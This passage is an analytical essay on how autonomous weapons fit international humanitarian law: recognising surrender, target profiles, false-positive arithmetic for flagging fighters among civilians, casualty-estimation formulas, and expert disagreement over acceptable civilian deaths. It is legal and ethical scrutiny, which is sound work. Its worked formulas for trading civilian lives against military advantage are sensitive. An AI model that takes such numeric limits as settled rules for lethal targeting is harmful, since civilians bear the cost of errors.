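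This seems reasonable for a munition that dives from a great height onto a gun position, but less convincing for a small drone that flies along the trench and picks out soldiers one by one. Unlike the pilot, who kills the wounded man by attacking the position he is in, the drone selects the man himself, from a distance at which an infantryman would have seen that he had lost a leg. If the army could have fitted a better camera or kept an operator watching over a radio link, it is hard to accept that the information was not reasonably available.

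Sparrow offers three standards for how reliably a weapon must recognise surrender, but doesn't choose between them. The weapon might have to do as well as soldiers actually do in the field, as well as they would do if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who only wants fewer wrongful deaths should accept a weapon as soon as it does better than real soldiers, while someone who thinks an attacker owes something to each person who surrenders will want at least the standard of reasonable effort. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet the standard, though in 2015 he expected recognition to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

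A military can also make surrender easier to recognise by choosing its targets. A tank crew that wants to surrender will typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out, and a submarine crew will surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow thinks robots might plausibly recognise both. He finds no widely agreed signal of surrender in air-to-air combat that a robot could miss, although Wood says pilots can waggle their wings. Sparrow also considers giving troops radio beacons that signal surrender. But insurgents would not have them, and if only beacons counted as surrender, a soldier who had lost his could not surrender to a machine.

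The time between launch and impact matters too. Some torpedoes may run for forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow considers the strike a tragedy but not a war crime. He is undecided about weapons "on a long leash", which roam a wide area and might strike months later.

### Submarines, trucks and bridges

The status of objects can change as well. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a hill can become one because of its location, a bridge because the enemy is about to cross it (its purpose), and a hotel because troops are staying there (its use).

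A target profile works best for objects that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. Such a weapon is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. A weapon that looks for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over is much more dangerous, because civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving similar trucks. A civilian truck that the army requisitions to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. It becomes a civilian object again when its owner gets it back and resumes civilian use, even though its shape has not changed.

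Such trucks are common. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of equipment.

The bridge is harder still to classify, because its status depends on what the enemy plans to do. The ICRC considers the clues to enemy intentions too varied and dependent on context to fit a general profile. It concludes that users will find it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that a weapon strikes only military objectives unless the targets are military by nature.

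Even a tank may be attacked only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and destroying one that has stood in a museum since 1950 offers none. Some anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or ground vibrations, and Wood warns that they can mistake construction or farm machinery for tanks. A commander can guard against these errors by checking the area for museums, farms and building sites. It is much harder to find out in advance whether an ordinary truck will be carrying soldiers when the weapon reaches it.

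### The case against weapons that target people

The ICRC's objection to anti-personnel autonomous weapons builds on this contrast. A tank usually remains a military objective between the weapon's activation and its strike, but a person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The user cannot check that person's status beforehand, and a general profile cannot cover all the ways people who are out of the fight behave. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations.

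It also invokes the ban on denying quarter in Article 40, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors. A swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity might leave no survivors even if the commander did not want that. Sparrow points out that this argument depends on whether the ban requires attackers to safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it intentionally. Attackers do not usually have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they fire, which favours the narrower reading. But a commander who knows that his weapons will keep shooting people who are surrendering is harder to defend than one who merely gives no warning.

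Many states have banned anti-personnel mines but not other mines, which is a precedent for stricter rules on weapons that target people than on those that target objects. Soldiers, unlike tanks, can be wounded or surrender, and this is a good reason for the difference in treatment. But the argument from distinction rests mostly on the risk that a weapon will fail to recognise wounds or surrender, so little of it would apply to a weapon that recognised them as well as a conscientious infantryman does.

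### Weapons and the ways people use them

Schmitt and Thurnher object to the inference that a weapon is unlawful because it cannot distinguish. Some weapons are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, which are illegal even against enemy soldiers, while others are lawful but can be used unlawfully, as when someone shoots a prisoner with a rifle. They argue that a weapon that cannot distinguish is unlawful in itself only if nobody could ever use it without putting civilians at excessive risk.

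Schmitt and Thurnher compare autonomous weapons to the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit the military objectives in those cities reliably, so firing them there was unlawful. But Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian at all could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes. Schmitt and Thurnher add that autonomous weapons should not be held to a higher legal standard than weapons that humans operate. Fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and when they fooled human soldiers, that never made the soldiers' weapons unlawful.

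The desert example refutes the claim that distinction rules out every autonomous weapon, but it leaves out the tank crews, who can surrender or lie wounded beside their tanks. A weapon that recognises only tanks will also hit one whose crew are standing on the hull with their hands up. The commander therefore needs some reason to think that nobody will have surrendered by the time it strikes. He also makes the distinction himself, by choosing a place without civilians, so the example doesn't show that IHL can be followed without human judgement.

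Wood agrees that distinction regulates how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves, and he applies this to a harder case. An enemy headquarters in a city contains mostly soldiers, but also five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, and an autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms very well, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians.

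Wood argues that using the drone would not breach distinction, because the attacker directs it at a military objective, the headquarters, just as he would direct the bomb. The drone itself cannot attack anybody in the legal sense, because an attack requires someone who acts and a drone only "executes processes". Because attackers must minimise civilian harm, Wood thinks choosing the bomb would be illegal.

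The ICRC would describe the case differently. It counts as an attack each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object, so shooting the cleaner would be an attack on a civilian, though a mistaken one. Wood is surely right that the drone is better than the bomb, since fewer people die. But he makes it too easy to say that the attacker directed the drone only at the headquarters. If an officer sent in commandos with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing that the cleaners carry mops, most people would ask why he hadn't told them to look first. Article 57 obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians. The drone has a camera, so it is fair to ask why nobody is looking through it. There may be a good reason, such as the enemy jamming the link. But Wood gives the attacker only a bomb and an autonomous drone,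 which leaves out the option of having a person look through the camera.

### A worked example

How many civilians a weapon wrongly flags depends on who is there as well as on how good the weapon is. Suppose that 200 fighters without uniforms are hiding in a town of 10,000 people. The weapon's software detects 95% of fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians. It then flags

- 0.95 × 200 = 190 fighters, and
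- 0.01 × 9,800 = 98 civilians.

Of the 288 people flagged, 98 (34%) are civilians. Yet the software classified 9,892 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 99%. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians produces many wrong flags.

In general, if fighters make up a share *p* of the population, the software detects a share *d* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of civilians, then the share of civilians among those flagged is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. Changing the numbers makes a large difference:

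| Situation (10,000 people) | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with 200 fighters | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| Same software, only 20 fighters | 19 | about 100 | 84% |
| Same software, 9,000 fighters in and around a large base | 8,550 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Town with 200 fighters, stricter trigger (detects 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 120 | about 10 | 8% |

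With the same software, the share of civilians among those flagged ranges from 0.1% to 84%. This supports Schmitt and Thurnher, as well as Wood, because whether the weapon is tolerable depends on where it is used. It also counts against the view that a good test score makes a weapon safe to use in towns. The stricter trigger cuts the number of civilians flagged by nine-tenths but also lets 80 of the 200 fighters go, which distinction permits.

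Soldiers with the same error rates as the software would flag as many civilians. A human reviewer could help. Suppose she rejects 90% of the civilians whom the software flags in the town and approves 90% of the fighters. That leaves 171 fighters and about 10 civilians, so the share of civilians falls from 34% to 5%. A second sensor with the reviewer's error rates would do equally well. Independent information reduces the errors, whether it comes from a person or a device, and a reviewer who sees only the blurry image that misled the software may well repeat its mistakes.

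### A human or a more reliable weapon

Cases like these seem to show a need for reliable weapons, strict triggers and careful limits on use, more than a need for a human to approve each strike. In some cases, a human may be the best available way to get reliability. The thief's status, for example, depends on intelligence that a target profile leaves out. That is a reason to involve a human in such cases as long as nothing else works as well.

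In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that if autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, they become acceptable once people believe they can. Campaigners who want a permanent ban therefore need another argument.

Asaro would require a human decision however well a machine distinguished civilians from combatants. He thinks distinction also means considering the lives that an attack might take. This requirement is difficult to find in the text of the treaty. An attacker who told civilians from combatants and struck only military objectives would comply with Article 48, even if he never considered the lives of the enemy soldiers he killed. Asaro himself says that the need to consider lives is more obvious in decisions about proportionality, where somebody has to weigh them against a military objective.

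## Proportionality: weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The proportionality rule requires an attacker to forecast the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm would be excessive compared with the advantage. Armies already use computers for much of the forecasting, so the dispute over autonomous weapons is mainly about that judgment.

### Two forecasts and a comparison

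To forecast the harm from striking the rocket launcher parked beside the apartment block, the commander needs to know how many people are at home, how far the blast will reach and how well the walls will withstand it. He also has to count indirect harm, such as people falling ill from dirty water next week if the missile will cut the cable that powers the district's water pumps. The ICRC holds that such effects count however late or far away they occur, provided the attacker could reasonably foresee them.

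To forecast the advantage, the commander has to judge how likely the missile is to destroy the launcher and what the enemy would otherwise do with it. The ICRC interprets the rule as requiring the advantage to be substantial and relatively close, so he can't count a vague hope that the explosion will demoralise the enemy.

These questions are hard, but they are factual. Even if the commander is confident that the strike will kill two residents and save a fuel depot, he can't learn from further intelligence whether those deaths would be excessive, because that is a question of value. He also has to make value judgments if he wants to express the expected harm as a single figure, because the treaty lumps together deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects without specifying how many broken legs or ruined flats are as bad as one death.

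The rule concerns what the attacker should expect, so the actual death toll doesn't show whether he broke it. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. He has complied if five was not excessive. Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators must likewise consider only the information available at the time of the decision. A commander who expected fifteen deaths for a trivial gain has broken the rule even if nobody died. Anyone assessing a machine's strikes would therefore have to examine its forecasts as well as its results.

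### The reasonable commander

The best-known judicial statement of the standard comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose corps besieged Sarajevo. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available to the perpetrator, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. One of the incidents in the case was the shelling of a football match. The tribunal accepted that a significant number of soldiers were there, but it thought the harm to a crowd of about 200, including many children, would clearly be excessive.

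The phrase "reasonable military commander" comes from a committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee used it to explain whose values should count, and admitted that commanders with different backgrounds would not always agree in close cases. In *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (2013), Bohrer and Osiel also expect reasonable commanders to differ often in how they weigh civilian harm against military advantage, even when the facts are fairly clear. They describe the law as giving this flexibility priority over consistent answers.

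Proportionality is judged by what a well-informed person could have expected from the attack. This is a test for assessing a decision, so its reference to a person does not establish that a human must make the judgement. A court can apply it whether the attacker got the figures from a sergeant or a computer. The court does need an actual perpetrator whose information it can examine, and the commander who activates an autonomous munition seems to qualify. The standard also leaves a wide margin, so a machine's answer would only have to be one that a reasonable commander could have given, though nobody has defined where the range of reasonable answers ends.

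### Why the comparison might need a person

Critics of autonomous weapons often start from the lack of a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). The easy problem is to limit civilian harm by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well, and software can help with this. The hard problem is to decide whether to use lethal force at all in a given situation. Sharkey thinks this requires human judgement because there is no known metric for disproportionate suffering.

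Like a computer, a human commander has no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, but decides anyway. The lack of a unit shows that nobody can calculate the right answer from the facts alone, but not that people find the right answer when they decide.

Another argument is that the military advantage of the same strike changes during a war. The law professor Markus Wagner argues in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that proportionality calls for a qualitative judgement in each case, and he doubts that anyone could program a weapon to make it. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban, accept much of his premise. In their example, an attack on a command post is expected to kill five civilians whether it happens early in the war or when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat, but the early attack brings more advantage. A tank firing effectively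 on friendly troops is also a more valuable target than an identical tank far from the front. A weapon's camera might show the tank firing but won't show how close the enemy is to defeat.

Asaro goes further and thinks that proportionality judgements partly set the values they weigh. On this view, a commander who decides that a launcher isn't worth two residents' lives is helping to set their relative value rather than discovering it. Courts do something similar when they award damages for a lost leg, since a leg had no correct price until their awards helped to establish one. A program that can predict the next award might still not be entitled to set it, as with the program that predicts jury verdicts.

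This argument is better than the one about the lack of a common unit, because it explains why a person should choose when there is nothing to calculate. But it supports human judgement at an earlier point than Asaro wants. Courts publish their awards with reasons, and other courts follow them, whereas a commander's decision about one launcher is usually secret and binds nobody. If anyone in an army sets the value of civilian lives much as a court does, it is the officers and lawyers who write the general limits on civilian harm before the strike. To justify requiring a human decision in each case, Asaro would have to show that situations differ so much that no general limit could be fair to the people in them.

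### How armies estimate civilian deaths

The US military forecasts civilian harm using a procedure called the collateral damage estimation methodology. Planners first check that the target is valid and look for civilian objects within range of the weapon's effects. They then check whether a different warhead, fuse or angle of attack would keep those objects out of danger. If not, they estimate casualties from the blast effects, the construction of the buildings and the number of people likely to be inside.

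Suppose 60 people are in the apartment block at night, a quarter of them are in the part that the missile would damage, and planners expect one in five of those people to die. The estimate is 60 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3 deaths. If only 20 people are at home during the day, the estimate falls to 1.

Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could do this kind of analysis, because the analysis uses objective data and scientific algorithms. That seems right for predicting the blast. The number of residents is much less certain, since half of them may have fled, or some may have taken in relatives from the next town. But a human planner has this problem too.

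Armies compare the estimate with a cut-off, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must refer the strike to a superior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that the estimate only determines who must approve the attack. That person must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Killing three civilians to destroy an empty lorry would be unlawful even though the number is far below the cut-off, while a strike above the cut-off may be lawful if the target is important enough.

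A casualty cut-off becomes dangerous when officers treat it as permission to kill up to that number. Crawford (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that an order after the attacks of 7 October 2023 authorised Israeli officers to risk killing up to 20 people in each airstrike targeting Hamas. If officers took such an order as permission to kill 20 people for any Hamas target, humans would be making every decision without weighing civilian harm against military advantage in each case.

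### Limits that a person sets and a machine applies

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher propose numerical limits for autonomous weapons. A human would decide beforehand how much civilian harm a type of target generally justifies, and the weapon would strike only if it estimated that the harm would stay within that limit. They think killing one civilian to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If the fighting was so light that destroying a tank didn't justify any civilian deaths, the commander would not use a weapon with that fixed limit.

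Because military advantage depends so much on the situation, Schmitt and Thurnher say the limit on civilian harm must be either very conservative or adjustable. The commander could set it just before launch, or revise it by radio while the weapon is searching. Later weapons might adjust it themselves under rules that people had given them. Those rules might allow more harm when the weapon finds a group of tanks than when it finds one, because each tank in a group is part of a greater threat. They might also allow more for a tank driving towards the front than for one driving away.

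Human Rights Watch objected that no one could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes of human judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the legal standard is reasonableness, for humans and machines alike, so the limit on civilian harm doesn't need "surgical precision". In 2013 they thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage robustly on their own, and they expected humans to go on making the proportionality decision when they launched, programmed or redirected a weapon. So they and Asaro both want a human to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but they disagree about whether one decision may cover a whole class of strikes.

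The proposal's weakness is that its fixed limit on civilian deaths would only generally be proportionate. If destroying the average tank justifies one civilian death, destroying some tanks justifies none. The ICRC says the user of an autonomous weapon must ensure that every possible strike will be proportionate. To meet this test, a fixed limit would have to be proportionate even for the least valuable tank the weapon might foreseeably find, so it would often be zero.

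### A launcher that stops mattering

Suppose the commander releases a munition to search for an hour and sets a limit of five expected civilian deaths for a strike on this type of launcher. Five is defensible at that point because the launcher is about to fire on a bridge that hundreds of his troops are crossing. Half an hour later, the troops are across and the enemy has no rockets left. Ten minutes after that, the munition finds the launcher, estimates that four residents will die, and strikes.

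The munition's estimate of four civilian deaths may be perfect, and it is below the limit of five. But that limit rests on an outdated judgement of the launcher's military value. The launcher is now worth almost nothing to either side, so four deaths are excessive.

Whether the commander broke the law depends on what he could have foreseen when he activated the munition, and on whether he learned of the change in time to call it off. A pilot with the same orders and a dead radio might well have made the same strike, since he wouldn't have known about the bridge or the rockets either. But he would have had some chance of noticing something odd, such as the missing crew and the open doors. An engineer can program a munition to check for a crew, but only if he thinks of it beforehand.

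A munition that adjusts its own limit on civilian harm could respond only to changes in military advantage that it can detect with its own sensors. It could check whether a launcher still has rockets on its rails, much as Schmitt and Thurnher propose checking which way a tank is heading, but it couldn't see that troops had crossed a bridge twenty kilometres away. To account for changes like that, it would need a radio link or a search so short that little could change.

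The commander might instead lower the limit on civilian deaths to allow for the risk that the launcher will no longer matter when the munition finds it. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that it will still matter, and destroying it would then justify up to five deaths, he could set the limit at four (80% of five). The ICRC would not accept this, because it wants every possible strike to comply with the law after the user has taken account of reasonably foreseeable changes.

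Taken literally, that seems too strict, because every attacker averages over things he doesn't know, including a gunner whose shell takes half a minute to land. Some of that ignorance is unavoidable, but an attacker who sends a weapon out for an hour creates more of it. If he could release the munition for ten minutes at a time and check on the bridge in between, he has no good excuse for averaging over the whole hour.

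### Writing the test as a formula

Some computer scientists and lawyers have tried to write the whole test down formally. Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers did so in *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), which sets out how a device could check its own possible actions against the rules. The basic logic of such a test is easiest to see with invented numbers:

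1. **List the options.** The munition could fire a large missile at the launcher now, fire a small one now, or wait twenty minutes while some residents leave and then fire the small one.
2. **Remove the options aimed at anything that is not a military objective.** All three are aimed at the launcher, so they stay.
3. **Forecast the results.** The large missile has a 95% chance of destroying the launcher and will kill 4 civilians on average. The small one has an 80% chance and will kill 1. Waiting lowers the chance to 50%, because the launcher may drive off, and the average number of deaths to 0.2.
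4. **Compare harm with advantage.** Let *H* be the expected number of deaths, *A* the expected advantage in points, and *k* the number of deaths that one point of advantage can justify. An option passes if *H* ≤ *k* × *A*. Suppose that destroying the launcher is worth 10 points and *k* is 0.3. The large missile has an expected advantage of 9.5 points, which justifies 2.85 deaths, so it fails. The small missile may cause up to 2.4 deaths and waiting may cause up to 1.5, so both pass.
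5. **Choose among the options that pass.** Waiting causes less harm but brings less advantage, so the program needs a further rule about how much advantage to give up for the residents' sake.

If *k* is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the large missile may cause up to 4.75 deaths and passes, although none of the forecasts has changed. The 10 points and the 0.3 are value judgments. Better cameras or blast models wouldn't supply them, and the treaty doesn't contain them. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says of the coefficient *k* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

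The formula at least makes the choice visible. A lawyer who reads *k* = 0.3 in the code can ask who chose it and why, which is harder to do with a commander's intuition. But the formula may also give a false impression of the law. The treaty bans "excessive" harm, and Schmitt and Thurnher deny that this is a matter of comparing the number of civilian deaths with the number of combatants put out of action. Nothing in the treaty's text implies a single exchange rate for every launcher in every war.

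### A 30% chance of ten deaths

The formula contains another choice that is easy to miss. Suppose that a strike on the launcher has a 30% chance of killing ten people, who may or may not be sheltering in the basement, and otherwise kills nobody. A different strike would certainly kill three people. Both kill three on average, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. But "expected" can mean other things than the average:

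| Reading of "expected" harm | 30% chance of ten deaths | Three certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 3 | 3 |
| Most likely outcome | 0 | 3 |
| Worst realistic outcome | 10 | 3 |

If destroying the launcher justifies up to five civilian deaths, the gamble is lawful under the average and most-likely readings but not under the worst-case reading. If it justifies only two, the gamble is lawful only under the most-likely reading. The attack that is certain to kill three civilians is lawful under all three readings if the limit is five, and unlawful under all three if the limit is two.

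Expected civilian harm can't mean the most likely outcome. A commander might order twenty strikes, each with a 30% chance of killing ten civilians and a 70% chance of killing none. Before each strike, he could truthfully say that probably nobody would die. Yet he should expect about 60 deaths in total, and the chance that nobody would die in any of the strikes is less than one in a thousand (0.7^20). Using the worst possible outcome would overstate the harm, because almost any missile could go astray and hit a full bus. The average number of deaths seems the most sensible starting point. Someone could still reasonably treat one strike that kills ten people as worse than several that kill ten between them, and so count a 30% chance of killing ten as more than three deaths.

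The gamble also differs from the certain deaths in practice, because the 30% reflects the commander's ignorance about the basement, and he may be able to find out whether anyone is there. If a drone could look through the basement window, or he could wait to see whether anyone comes out for water, the duty to take precautions would normally require him to do so. Looking more closely won't help the three people who will certainly die. A program that records both strikes only as 3 expected deaths loses this difference unless its designers add a rule about when to look again.

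### How far apart the experts are

Those who would require a human decision often assume that trained people can weigh civilian harm against military advantage reasonably well. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested this assumption. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, a Hebrew report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), describes the same experiment. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public.

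All participants read about an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and an attack on a fairly small air base, in random order. The text said that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate then said whether the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible at almost any cost in civilian lives, or permissible up to a number of civilian deaths they specified. They could also decline to answer. The researchers varied details that should make no difference, such as whether the attack had already happened or was still to come. Some participants first judged an attack that would kill 30 civilians, which let the researchers test whether seeing this figure moved their own numbers closer to 30.

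Most of the academics and officers avoided the two extreme answers, while the public split fairly evenly between the extremes and a number. Academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings, likewise found that proportionality judgements respond to relevant facts. But the numbers that people gave were very far apart:

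| Maximum civilian deaths | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

Even without the highest and lowest quarters, the academics' answers about the headquarters differ by a factor of ten. Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of agreement, in which the range of the middle half of a group's answers should be no greater than the median. None of the four groups of experts (American academics, non-American academics, American officers and Israeli officers) passed for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of range to median of 1.15 for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 for American officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American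 ones. Neither combat experience nor the academics' discipline made a real difference. The figure of 30 deaths swayed the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among officers.

Officers in a real headquarters might differ less than the participants in the experiment did, because they would have more than a short description to go on, as well as lawyers and colleagues to argue with. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor commenting in the report by Statman and colleagues, suspects that some of the spread comes from different guesses about how useful the attacks would be. If so, the participants disagreed partly about the facts. He also blames the vagueness of the rule and people's conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, which more information wouldn't remove.

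The results seem at first to favour machines. If one expert would allow 50 civilian deaths and another 500, it is hard to argue that humans know better than a program that allows 125. A program would also answer the same question the same way every time, whatever number it had just seen.

But the results are also a problem for programmers, who can't train the software on correct answers if the experts don't agree on what those are. Combining the experts' answers doesn't solve this. The academics' median for the headquarters was 125 deaths, but their mean was 2,027 because a few people gave enormous figures. The officers' median was 50 and their mean was 11,448, so a programmer who used the officers' mean instead of their median would let the weapon kill over two hundred times as many civilians. An officer with extreme views can do that much harm only where he has authority, while an army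 might copy one bad limit into thousands of weapons.

The experiment therefore weakens both the argument that humans should decide because they decide reliably and the hope that engineers could find the right limit by consulting experts. It does little to weaken Asaro's argument that somebody has to set the values, and arguably supports it, since on these figures there is no agreed value to look up. But Asaro also hopes that human judgement will protect people from arbitrary killing, and if one officer would judge an attack on the headquarters lawful and another would judge it unlawful, the residents' lives depend on which officer is on duty.

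Amichai Cohen, another law professor who responds in the same report, thinks the experiment tests the wrong thing. In his view, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to collect intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where they can and investigate afterwards. He points out that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions, and that no conviction has rested on excessive harm alone. On this account, the number matters less than the care taken in reaching it. This supports the case for human involvement, but all of these duties apply before or after the strike, and a commander could fulfil most of them before activating a munition.

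*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the experiment, goes further and suggests viewing the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. If proportionality depended on whether the attacker decided as a conscientious person would, a machine with good forecasts and a sensible limit would still lack something the rule required. This may be the reading that most favours requiring a human decision. But it is far from the wording of the treaty, which concerns harm and advantage and doesn't mention the attacker's character.

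More practically, Kremnitzer suggests expressing the military advantage in lives wherever possible. If destroying the launcher would save ten people, the commander can compare that number with the number of civilians the attack is expected to kill. He can also ask how many of his own country's civilians he would think it acceptable for the enemy to kill for the same gain. This would make the comparison easier for people and programs, but not automatic. If the ten people are soldiers, someone must still decide how a soldier's life compares with a civilian's. Lawyers also disagree about whether the safety of the attacking force counts as military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher think it doesn't. If it did, the answer might differ between a crewed aircraft and a drone, because a drone has no crew on board.

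### One strike or the attack as a whole

The analysis so far assumes that the commander knows which strike he is weighing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on proportionality ties the rule to the harm expected from a specific attack. But several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, maintain that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack "as a whole", not from isolated parts of it. The American law of war manual takes a similar view.

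There is a good reason for this. Suppose ten radars guard the approach to an important enemy base, and destroying any one achieves nothing because its neighbours cover the gap. Destroying all ten opens the way for a raid. If each strike will probably kill one civilian and the commander must consider each radar alone, he cannot lawfully attack any of them, even if the raid is easily worth ten deaths.

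If civilian harm and military advantage could be averaged over any set of strikes, almost any attack could be excused. Suppose that nine strikes in a week endanger nobody, while a tenth will kill nine civilians and destroy a single lorry. The average is less than one death per strike, but that doesn't justify the tenth strike. A commander could even extend the period to cover the entire war. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't*, which is about Gaza, rejects this reasoning. IHL contains no threshold for a whole conflict, and an overall ratio of civilian to combatant deaths can't by itself make a campaign proportionate or disproportionate.

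The ICRC takes a middle position, that even an attack considered as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. If a state launches loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air-defence system, it may judge each strike by its contribution to that attack. If the strikes have no such connection, it must weigh each one separately. This position permits the attack on the ten radars but forbids the one on the lorry, because hitting the lorry contributes nothing to the other nine strikes.

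When a commander releases an autonomous munition that may strike several times, the proportionality judgement depends heavily on whether he assesses each strike separately or all of them together. He can forecast the total harm better than the harm from any particular strike, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Assessing the strikes together would therefore make advance judgement much easier, but it would also let him approve a release knowing that one or two of the strikes would probably be indefensible. The ICRC's position rules this out because it still requires every strike to be proportionate.

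Judging the attack as a whole also makes the value of each strike depend on the others. If four of the ten munitions miss, the raid may be cancelled, and destroying the remaining radars would then bring no advantage that could justify a civilian death. A commander following the attack would know this at once, but a munition still circling above the tenth radar would keep applying its old limit on civilian harm unless a person or another munition sent it an update.

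## Military necessity: whether the force serves a military purpose

Asaro names military necessity alongside distinction and proportionality, but he uses only the other two to argue that the law needs human judgement. He does quote a line from the ICRC's guidance that bears on necessity, though he doesn't develop the point. Under that guidance, even when a civilian has lost his protection by joining in the fighting, the "kind and degree of force" that soldiers use against him must comply with IHL. If this means that nobody may kill a lawful target needlessly, somebody has to ask before each killing whether it is needed, which is close to what Asaro wants. If it means only that attackers must obey the other rules, necessity adds very little to his argument.

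### A permission and a limit

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016), a doctoral thesis from Leiden, traces the idea of military necessity to Grotius, who in 1625 condemned violence that served only to display strength. Two documents of the 1860s gave the principle its modern form.

Francis Lieber, a law professor, drafted the Lieber Code in 1863 as instructions for the Union army in the American Civil War. The code defines military necessity as the need for measures that are lawful and indispensable for securing the ends of the war. It permits soldiers to kill armed enemies, and other people whose deaths are unavoidable in the fighting. It rules out cruelty, meaning suffering inflicted for its own sake or for revenge. Lieber believed that "sharp wars are brief" and that vigorous fighting was therefore kinder in the end.

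The words "also lawful" mean that military necessity does not excuse breaking the other rules, although a few rules contain an exception for it. For example, Article 54 of Additional Protocol I protects crops and water supplies, but in extreme cases an army may destroy those on its own territory to keep them from an invader.

In the second document, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced small exploding bullets. They reasoned that the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do so. A soldier with an ordinary bullet in his thigh is already out of the battle. If the bullet then explodes, he suffers more or dies, but this does not weaken his army any further in that battle.

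The British military manual now combines the permission and the limit in its definition of military necessity. A state may use the degree and kind of force needed to make the enemy submit as early as possible "with the minimum expenditure of life and resources", provided that force is not otherwise prohibited. Because the definition doesn't specify whose lives, a general could read it as advice to win quickly and lose few of his own soldiers, or as a duty to spare enemy soldiers when killing them serves no military purpose.

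### What a human is supposed to add

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with military necessity because applying it takes human judgement. The report gives the example of a robot sentry that has just shot an intruder. The intruder might be dying, faking an injury, or slightly hurt and easy to detain, and a robot that can't tell may shoot him again unnecessarily. Euronews' *Robots 'must not be given license to kill'* (2016) reports that the organisation again used the example of a wounded combatant, as a case that even the most skilled artificial intelligence could not assess.

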